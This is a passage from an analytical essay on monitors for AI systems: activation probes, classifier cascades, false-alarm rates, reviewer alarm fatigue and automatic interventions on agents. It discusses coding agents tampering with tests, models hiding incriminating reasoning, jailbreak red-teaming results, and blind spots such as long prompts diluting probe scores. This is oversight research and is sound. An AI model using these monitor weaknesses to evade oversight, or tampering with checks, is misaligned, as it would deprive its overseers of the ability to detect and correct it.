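| 100 | 90 | 410 | 18% |
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 1.8% |

Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, so any of these rows could describe their system. But even if every flag was false, the false-alarm rate would be only about 0.05%, a hundredth of the strictest false-alarm limit in Gao's tests.

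A tampering monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.05% per task would be useful. With 100,000 tasks a day, ten cases of tampering and 90% detection, it would raise about 50 false alarms and 9 true ones, a precision of 15%. The monitor in the earlier example raised 498 false alarms for the same 9 true ones. But Anthropic's 0.05% rate is per exchange, and a coding task can contain many exchanges. If a task has 50 and false alarms are independent, that rate becomes about 2.5% per task.

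Some users may also have a much higher flag rate than the average. When the researchers set the probe and the separate classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. Suppose that a probe flags 500 of every million requests, and that scientific requests make up 1% of traffic but 400 of those flags. The probe would then flag 4% of scientific requests and about 0.01% of all others.

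A threshold set on WildChat can also produce a different refusal rate in production. Cunningham and colleagues set both the older design and the single classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on production traffic they refused 0.073% and 0.038% respectively. Users therefore saw fewer refusals than the target, but refusal rates don't measure whether detection also fell.

A low flag rate is not evidence of good detection. The researchers warn that errors in implementation or configuration can make even a perfect classifier ineffective. To test detection, they paid outsiders to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The older design had 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times the rate. But with only one failure observed, the new design's true failure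 rate could still be higher than the older design's, so the improvement in robustness is less certain than the cost saving.

### Google's probes and the trouble with long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Harmless requests can look very similar, such as a student asking how a famous data breach worked or a programmer wanting code checked for vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind says the findings informed its deployment of probes in Gemini, but the results below come from test sets, not from that deployment.

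The researchers compare classifiers by a weighted average of their error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks or 25 points of false alarms on security questions. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare and because they want to flag almost no ordinary prompts but accept an occasional alarm on a security question.

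The ten-to-one weighting applies to rates, so it doesn't mean that one false alarm is worse than one missed attack. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the weighting would suit an operator who considers one missed attack about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm.

The researchers chose the threshold using validation data that contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so harmless security questions did not affect it. The probes' training data did include such questions, but the researchers kept the jailbreaks for the test, along with the long prompts for all but one probe. The table shows the resulting error rates for some of the classifiers.

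| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 11% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10% | 0% | 88% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 1.9% | 17% | 44% | 0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring window | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
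| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 14% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The long prompts contain whole codebases and average more than 900,000 tokens. If an ordinary token scores −1 and every token in a 200-token harmful request scores 5, the request raises the average score of a 900,000-token prompt by only 0.0013. A linear probe that averages over all tokens can't detect such a small change. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but its weights are still spread over the whole prompt, and it missed 88% of the long attacks.

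If a prompt is scored by its highest-scoring tokens instead, a harmful request counts in full however long the prompt is, but so does any stray high score among 900,000 harmless tokens. The third probe in the table missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the ordinary long prompts.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a middle course. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes a weighted average within each window, and keeps the highest result:

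score = max over t of ( Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ ),

where each sum runs over the ten tokens ending at position t, vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is the weight that the probe has learnt to give it. A harmful passage can fill a window, so the rest of the prompt doesn't dilute it, while a stray token has to share its window with nine others. Anthropic's smoothing over 16 tokens serves much the same purpose.

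Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times as much compute. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. Its best design flagged 0.1% of ordinary short prompts and missed 4.8% of the long attacks. The error bars on the overall scores are wide, and the differences among the leading designs are not statistically significant.

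The 16 classifiers that Kramár and colleagues compared had false-alarm rates of 0.1% to 1.9% on ordinary short prompts and zero to 82% on ordinary long prompts, so a test on short prompts would not have exposed the problem. Coding agents often work with very long inputs, so a tampering probe could easily have the same problem.

### When a second stage removes false alarms

The selected probe flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, or 7,000 per million. That would be far too many to refuse or send to people, but another model can check them. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. It passes prompts in between to a language model, as in the theory of abstention described earlier. When the system deferred about 8% of prompts to Gemini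 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars overlap. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

Anthropic's probe cannot cause a refusal without the second model, whereas Google's can if the score is high enough. Google's design saves some model calls, but the second model does not check harmless prompts with extreme scores. This could be a poor trade-off for a tampering monitor, because highly unusual work may be especially likely to produce extreme scores.

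The first threshold can be loose because each escalation costs little. In the earlier cost model, a $50 review was worthwhile when the probability of tampering was above 0.28%. If a call to a second model costs one cent and catches tampering as well as the review does, that break-even probability drops to about 1 in 1.8 million. Escalating 5.5% of 100,000 daily tasks would cost $55 a day with the second model, compared with $275,000 with human reviewers.

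Even a low flag rate per call can disrupt many episodes if each flag halts the agent. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, a leak-detection probe with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls raised at least one flag in 59% of episodes. Sending each flagged call to another model would mean reviewing about 5% of calls, but halting the agent at the first flag would end more than half of the episodes early. The study therefore also sets the threshold by episode, so that about one in twenty harmless episodes contains a flag, and tests a design that halts the agent only when two detectors flag the same call.

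The second stage is useful only if it clears the harmless cases that set off the probe, however little each call costs. In this invented example, a developer has loosened the probe's threshold for the 100,000 daily tasks used earlier. The second model flags 90% of the tampering it receives and clears 99% of the familiar tasks. The last two columns differ only in how the second model treats novel tasks.

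| | Escalated by the probe | Final alarms if the model clears 99% of novel tasks | Final alarms if it clears half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering (10 tasks) | 9.5 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Benign novelty (2,000 tasks) | 1,200 | 12 | 600 |
| Familiar work (97,990 tasks) | 2,940 | 29 | 29 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 17% | 1.3% |

In the last column, the cascade raises about 640 alarms a day, compared with 507 for the single monitor with its stricter threshold, and catches slightly less tampering. The cascade's loose threshold passes hundreds of extra novel tasks to the second model, which fails to classify them as harmless.

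Cunningham and colleagues offer some evidence that a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes. The probe's and classifier's scores were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. But this evidence comes from attempted jailbreaks, so it is mainly about missed attacks. Two monitors can miss different attacks and still raise false alarms on the same unfamiliar chemistry question.

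Google's results are more concerning. On short, harmless security questions, the selected probe flagged 6.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14%. If their mistakes were independent, their flags would overlap on about 0.9% of these questions. If Flash flagged every question the probe did, the overlap would be 6.7%, and sending the probe's alarms to Flash would clear none of them. The separate rates don't show where the actual overlap falls between these two figures.

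Deferring more prompts to the larger language model reduced the overall error only up to a certain share of prompts. Beyond that, the error rose because the language model's less reliable verdicts were replacing confident and mostly correct ones from the probe.

A second model would probably help more if it had information the probe lacks. For a coding agent, the second model could run a hidden set of tests or compare the agent's report with the files it changed. Harmless novelty may confuse a model that reads the same transcript, but hidden tests can show that an unusual program is correct.

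### What developers disclose about other monitors

OpenAI also uses activation monitors to detect misuse. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new activation classifiers on two models, Sol and Terra, that focus on sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor that summarised the card, an alarm pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it resume. A false alarm that the check clears would then delay the answer only briefly.

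OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. If that means ten times as many blocks, and the amount of harmful activity hasn't changed, then either the older safeguards missed at least nine tenths of it or some of the additional blocks are false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can cause friction for harmless users, and lets people in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

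To detect misbehaviour by the model itself, OpenAI relies on classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and automatically stop it, as described in *Path to Astra* (2026). These classifiers read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, so they are not internal-state monitors in the sense used here. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the company applies them whenever the deployed model uses tools, which takes significant computing power.

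The effect of a false alarm depends on how the customer accesses the model. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the model continues, but for API customers, the task stops. OpenAI warns that false alarms can affect long-running agents and work that seems unrelated to security. Inside OpenAI, the monitoring system pages people who can stop the work, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

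In the one comparison of alarms that OpenAI publishes, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, which it may well be, but a lower detection rate could also account for some of the drop. The same overview says that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which would make misbehaviour harder to detect if the monitor reads that chain of thought. Without the absolute numbers and the share of flags that people confirmed, the comparison isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought, and activation monitors are an obvious candidate.

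OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier monitor for a model that works on its own for long periods. The monitor follows the whole session and can pause it, and the user may continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, missing only actions that OpenAI judged to be of low severity. This replay tests detection of known failures and can't measure how often the monitor interrupts sessions without misbehaviour. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to cause fewer needless interruptions.

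None of these three posts states how many alarms the monitors raise, how long people take to review one, or how many alarms are correct. The posts also don't describe an activation monitor designed to detect tampering or deception by the model.

Anthropic's risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6 has sections on automatic monitoring of how its staff use Claude Code and on monitoring of proposed changes to the company's code. According to Upstox, an Indian brokerage that also publishes news, Anthropic admitted in a February 2026 report that its external deployments lacked monitoring specific to sabotage.

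The missing precision figure would take little work to produce. Anthropic's system flags 500 exchanges in a million. If reviewers read 200 flagged exchanges chosen at random and judged them correctly, they could estimate precision to within about seven percentage points. At fifteen minutes each, that would take 50 hours. Measuring what the system misses would take far longer because, by the rule of three described earlier, putting a useful upper limit on so rare an event requires tens of thousands of reviews that find no cases.

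## What reviewers and automatic interventions do with mostly false alarms

Reviewing 200 alarms gives a good estimate of precision only if the reviewers judge them correctly, and people who see mostly false alarms may not. Even when a monitor flags the right task, the reviewer may respond late, while the agent keeps working and may finish the harm. The reviewer may also dismiss the alarm without looking, which takes almost no time but doesn't prevent the harm. Or the reviewer may examine the task and wrongly clear it, which takes a full review, and the developer may then add the task to the trusted data.

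Studies of alarm fatigue often count these failures together. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive care nurses, classes a response as ineffective if the nurse silences the alarm, responds late, ignores it or switches it off without investigation. The share of ineffective responses fell from 61% to 53% after the hospital introduced a manual, but the total doesn't show which failure became rarer.

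### Slower responses

In *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues examined whether nurses in a children's hospital respond more slowly to a patient's monitor after it has recently raised many alarms that needed no action. People often described alarm fatigue as a major threat to patients, but the researchers noted that little hospital data supported this. On regular wards, 99% of the alarms required no action, according to The Hospitalist's *99% of Medical-Device Monitoring Alerts Not Actionable* (2015).

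By 2016, two hospital studies had linked exposure to many alarms with slower responses. The link may not be causal, since a very sick child can both set off more alarms and keep the nurse busier. Bonafide and colleagues called their work exploratory because the sample was too small to adjust for several factors at once.

A follow-up study analyzed 551 hours of video covering 100 children and 38 nurses. Nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond to alarms, and fewer than 1% of alarms needed action, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary on a US patient-safety website. The average response time alone isn't evidence of fatigue, because a nurse may have been treating another child or may have correctly judged that the alarm could wait.

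Waiting to respond to an alert can even improve decisions. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots keep a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a small display for aircraft on a collision course. They were helped by an alert that was wrong about a quarter of the time. In one experiment it made ten false alarms and missed ten conflicts among 80 aircraft. In another, with a lower threshold, it made 16 false alarms and missed four conflicts. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task. The researchers had expected that a delay might improve accuracy, since an aircraft's path becomes clearer as it approaches.

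*Compliance* means acting when an alarm sounds, and *reliance* means trusting that all is well when it doesn't. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, while missed events reduce reliance. A pilot who relies on the alarm to signal problems can concentrate on flying, which may explain the better joystick performance.

These results don't extend to queues of mostly false alarms, because even the alert with the lower threshold was right in 42 of 58 cases, a precision of 72%.

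### Ignored alarms

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, for example about vaccines, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

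The researchers compared two explanations of alert fatigue. Clinicians may receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, or they may stop noticing an alert once they are used to it. The results gave more support to the first explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

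If the first association were causal, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept about 14% after one more reminder per visit and 10% after two. But the study compares clinicians who differ in other ways, and rejecting a reminder is often the right decision. The researchers also used repetition as a proxy for an alert being useless, because they couldn't judge each of more than a million alerts. They cite conflicting earlier results. In one study, doctors' responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, but a systematic review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

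An activation monitor that scores every step can likewise raise repeated alarms on one unusual task. Merging repeated alarms might therefore help. Erbacher wanted researchers to study this, but none of these studies tested it on reviewers of AI systems.

Newer hospital research also reports ignored alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, mostly positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Some staff ignored alarms that could have indicated a patient was getting worse, and some deliberately turned them off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a UK hospital study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant and overrode more alerts than those who received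 fewer than ten. According to the review, this study relied partly on nurses' own reports and can't establish cause.

Reviewers may also ignore alarms without complaining about them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, some participants reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they didn't rely on those alerts. An operator who only asks reviewers whether they are tired of alarms could therefore get a reassuring answer from people who no longer read the alarms.

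In 2013, attackers stole card data from customers of the US retailer Target, even though a new detection tool had found their malware. According to Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing about it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched off that function. The researchers suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alarm, and say that many security teams avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust their tools.

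### True cases that reviewers examine and miss

A reviewer who looks at every case can still miss the rare one that matters. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

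Critics suspected that people saw the target but answered "absent" too quickly out of habit. Participants could catch such mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last answer. If hasty answers explained every miss, reviewers might need little more than a way to change their last answer.

Rarity also affects experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service, spreading them over nine months to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later looked at all 100 scans together. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than in the later session, where half of the scans showed cancer.

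Another explanation is that people miss rare targets mostly because their attention lapses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) draw this conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, which tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. An undo button would be little help to a reviewer who missed a target through inattention.

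Whether reviewers miss a target may depend on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who are used to seeing deleted tests might similarly overlook something rarer, such as a manipulated timeout.

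#### The effect on the value of reviews

Someone who reviews only alarms encounters tampering at the rate at which alarms are true, not at the base rate in all traffic. In the example with 507 daily alarms, 1.8% are true, which is close to the rare condition in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. A more precise monitor could therefore also improve q, the share of tampering that reviewers recognise.

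If the laboratory miss rates applied to reviewers of coding agents, then with nine true alarms a day the reviewers would recognise about 8.4 cases of tampering at a 7% miss rate and 6.3 at a 30% miss rate. They would recognise only 2.4 if they did as badly as the players did with the rarest items. At $20,000 of harm per case, catching those 2.4 would still prevent about $48,600 of harm, more than the $25,350 cost of the reviews. The low-prevalence effect alone therefore wouldn't make reviews uneconomic in this example, though reviewers who ignored every alarm would prevent no harm.

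The effect also makes it harder to measure q with planted tampering cases. If a developer adds 50 of them to a day's 507 alarms, the share of true cases rises from 1.8% to almost 11%, and reviewers may do better than they would on an ordinary day. Adding one case a day would keep the share at about 2%, but the developer would need 50 days to collect 50 results.

#### Attempts to reduce the effect

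*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven attempts to improve people's search for rare targets, including forcing them to slow down and having them work in pairs. Only one improved detection. It interrupted the search with short periods in which targets were common and participants learned whether their answers were right. This also increased false alarms, so participants may simply have become more willing to report a target. If people reviewing a monitor's alarms changed in the same way, they could stop more honest work.

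*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards for rare targets reduced the low-prevalence effect, although prevalence affected performance more than reward did. Telling reviewers that a missed case could do great harm may therefore make them search more carefully, but it is unlikely to eliminate the effect.

### Is there a minimum reliability for a useful alert?

Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier work, including a 2007 paper by Wickens and Dixon, in which researchers estimated that an alert becomes worse than none when its reliability falls below about 75%. People may keep depending on such an alert even though they would do better without it.

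The 75% figure refers to reliability, the share of all verdicts that are correct, rather than precision, the share of alarms that are true. Erbacher objects to reliability as a measure in security work. The monitor with 507 daily alarms is 99.5% reliable, yet only 1.8% of its alarms are true. In the cockpit experiments, more than half of the aircraft were on a collision course, so reliability and precision were similar. They are very different when events are rare, so the 75% figure is of almost no use for judging a tampering monitor.

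Researchers also express the cut-off as a d′ of about 1.35, where d′ is the gap between the average scores of dangerous and harmless cases, measured in standard deviations. This measure doesn't depend on the base rate. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1.35 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83. Many of the probes described earlier exceed that, but people can still make poor use of a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people received advice from an automated aid with a d′ of 3, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.98, along with an estimate of the aid's certainty. Their decisions were far worse than good use of that advice would have allowed, and pairs of people worked together more efficiently than a person and the aid.

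Axelsson expected operators to lose faith in a detector by the time half of its alarms were false. The evidence from security centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks, is mixed. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false positives and two disagreed. One participant reported finding one real threat in every hundred alerts investigated, and another reported one in every four. In the interviews, a lead analyst said that 99% of the alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts didn't regard false positives as a major problem.

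Part of the disagreement is about what counts as false. Alahmadi and colleagues separate false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened, from *benign triggers*, where the detector correctly found what it was built to detect but the activity had a legitimate reason. For example, one company sold furniture called drop tables, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analysts attributed most of their supposed false positives to benign triggers.

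When an anomaly detector flags a legitimate but inventive program, that alarm is also a benign trigger. The program really is unusual, so measuring unusualness more accurately wouldn't remove the alarm. The reviewer needs to know why the customer wanted the program.

#### Why some false alarms are tolerable

If a reviewer could clear each of the 507 alarms in 30 seconds instead of fifteen minutes, the day's reviews would take about four hours instead of 127. At the same hourly cost, each review would cost $1.67 instead of $50. Reviews would then pay for themselves even if only one alarm in about 10,800 were true, assuming that reviewers still recognised 90% of tampering.

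That assumption is easy to violate. A reviewer can reasonably dismiss an alarm quickly when a hidden test has confirmed that the program works. But a reviewer may also dismiss one quickly because the last 50 alarms were false, which is not a good reason.

Explanations also make analysts more willing to use an alarm. Analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues trusted alarms from rules they had written for a specific organisation more than alarms from commercial products with hidden logic. The custom rules combined several sources of evidence, and the analysts knew why each one had fired. When a product gave no useful explanation, analysts had to examine the raw network traffic, and some lost respect for the alarm.

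People may accept many false alarms to guard against a disaster, but that doesn't give reviewers more time to check them. Yang, Iyer and Wang collected 115 million network alerts from one security centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day. They knew of 11 successful attacks in that period. A single attack may cause many alerts, so these figures don't give the centre's precision, but they show that a centre can receive millions of alerts for each successful attack it knows of.

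The minimum acceptable precision therefore depends on how long each review takes, what evidence comes with an alarm and what harm the alarm is meant to prevent. These factors also interact, because reviewers with good evidence need less time and make fewer mistakes.

### Checking an alarm from activations

An activation probe produces a number. If it scores individual tokens or steps, the reviewer can also see where the score rose and read those parts of the transcript most carefully. A supervised probe has a named target, such as a false statement, so the reviewer at least knows what to look for. An anomaly detector gives less guidance, because a large distance from the trusted data could have many causes.

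The closest evidence is the analysts' complaints about unexplained alarms. One said that analysts couldn't confirm whether anything bad had happened without seeing the content that triggered the signature. Another pointed out that encryption can hide this content even when the alarm is correct. Activations are similarly hard to check, because a reviewer can't recognise tampering by reading several thousand numbers.

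The reviewer can usually read the agent's transcript, but the transcript helps least in the cases where a developer would most want an internal-state monitor. If the transcript clearly shows tampering, a text monitor could have found it. If the transcript looks innocent and only the activations are suspicious, a reviewer who relies on the transcript will probably call the alarm false, even if it is correct. Correct alarms marked as false would lower the monitor's measured precision, and the operator might then raise the threshold or turn the monitor off.

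An independent check would avoid some of this. The reviewer could run the hidden tests described earlier or repeat the task from the flagged step. Showing the probe's score may also help the reviewer rank alarms, but the evidence on such displays is inconsistent. Wickens and Colcombe tested an alert with an intermediate "maybe" level. In their first experiment, this alert sped up responses when the joystick task was easy and slowed them when the task was hard. Overall, they found no benefit over an on-off alert.

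### What carries over to reviewers of AI systems

Based on the hospital and security studies, it is reasonable to expect that some reviewers of AI alarms will respond late or stop reading them and, based on the visual search experiments, that reviewers will miss real problems more often when those problems are rare. The size of each effect is conjecture because the tasks differ. A radiologist searches an image for a visible abnormality, while someone checking a coding agent may have to understand a program and decide whether a changed timeout was justified.

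Reviewers also get less feedback than nurses. A nurse who reaches the bedside can often see immediately whether a child is in danger, but a reviewer who clears a tampered program may never find out, and so can't learn from the mistake. The auditors in the sabotage study described earlier missed nearly half of the sabotaged assignments, even though sabotage was common. Reviewers could miss a larger share in a queue where fewer than 2% of alarms are true, because of the low-prevalence effect.

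The evidence gives only limited support to Turan's assumption that reviewers become less reliable with each additional case. Ancker and colleagues found that the number of alerts per visit and their repetition mattered, but the number of visits per year didn't. However, their data can't show how a clinician's judgement changes within a day, which is what Turan simulated.

A language model can do some of the triage, and if an operator starts a separate call for each alarm, fatigue won't build up as it can with a human reviewer. But if the model mistakes one kind of tampering for maintenance, it may repeat the mistake thousands of times, whereas a team of people might disagree about some of the cases and notice the problem. Telling the model that most alarms are false could also lead it to dismiss true ones too readily. These risks are plausible but aren't findings from the studies above. A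 developer could test for them by giving the model the same planted cases under different instructions.

### When stepping in does more harm than good

An operator could avoid the need for reviewers by interrupting the agent automatically whenever a monitor raises an alarm. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach using a separate critic model, not an activation probe. The critic was a language model that predicted whether an agent would fail at its task, and its predictions on new tasks had an AUROC of 0.94.

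The system intervened when the estimated probability of failure passed 60%. One method undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The other left the action in place and warned the agent that it would probably fail. The researchers tried both methods with raw and with calibrated probabilities. Each run allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions.

The experiments used three agents and three benchmarks: HotPotQA (questions that require several facts), GAIA (tests of general assistants) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without intervention, then with the best and worst of the four combinations.

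| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
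| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no intervention improved any agent's results, and MiniMax lost at least 25 percentage points. The only clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, where the agent nearly always failed anyway.

#### Recoveries and disruptions

An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. Let F be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the system rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

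F·r − (1 − F)·d,

which is positive only if

F > d / (r + d).

In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed about 89% of the time. The system rescued about 12% of the failing runs and ruined about 56% of the successful ones. At those rates, intervention helps only when the failure rate is above 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12), or about 82%, so it helped here. The agent succeeds at only about five tasks each time it attempts the set, so the 56% figure is a rough estimate. The researchers recommend running such a pilot for each agent and kind of work, and warn against assuming that the rates carry over.

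Much of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all, rather than from poor timing. On HotPotQA, Qwen completed 57% of tasks without intervention, 51% when the critic triggered interruptions, and 49% when interruptions were equally frequent but random. Raising the critic's threshold brought the completion rate to 54% at best.

Nearly all the ruined runs had an interruption in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. After the system undid a correct answer, the agent often abandoned it and began an unnecessary search. The search triggered more interventions until none were left. Allowing interventions only after the fifth step gave Qwen a success rate of 53%, almost as high as with the critic's best threshold.

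Even when the researchers counted only interventions on runs that would have failed, as if the critic were perfect, the gain on HotPotQA was just 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points. This requires extra computing and a way to recognise the better result, but it doesn't disturb a run in progress.

The researchers tested only two simple interventions and three agents. More specific feedback might work better, but their results were mixed when they tried it. When a short explanation replaced the generic warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 50% to 54%, still below its original 57%, while MiniMax's fell from 37% to 25%.

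#### Applying the result to tampering

The monitor's accuracy does affect r and d, because it determines which runs the system interrupts. To separate the two influences, let π be the precision of the alarms, counted by run. Let g be the chance that an interruption rescues a failing run, and k the chance that it ruins a sound one. If rescuing a run is worth as much as ruining one costs, interrupting helps when π·g > (1 − π)·k, or

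π > k / (g + k).

When most alarms are false, this condition holds only if interruptions very rarely damage sound runs. If k and g are equal, more than half of the alarms must be true.

Tampering differs from ordinary failure in two ways. First, an operator can prevent the harm by stopping a tampered task, even if the agent never completes it honestly, so g may be much higher than in these experiments. Second, missed tampering may cost far more than a ruined harmless task. With H as the harm and B as the cost of ruining harmless work, interrupting is worthwhile when

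π > k·B / (g·H + k·B).

An interruption might prevent 90% of the harm from a harmful task but ruin 30% of harmless tasks. At the earlier costs of $20,000 per harmful task and $500 per ruined harmless task, the required precision would be about 0.8%. The monitor with a precision of 1.8% would meet this requirement. Its nine true alarms would prevent $162,000 of harm a day, while interrupting the 498 harmless tasks would cost about $75,000. If every interruption ruined the task, interrupting would be no better than blocking every flagged task, which cost more than having no monitor in the earlier example.

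Nobody has measured g for tampering in these experiments. An agent that receives a warning might do the task honestly or try another form of tampering that the monitor doesn't detect. The damage to harmless work is easier to measure because it requires no monitor and no examples of tampering. A developer can interrupt honest runs at random and compare their results with those of uninterrupted runs on the same tasks.
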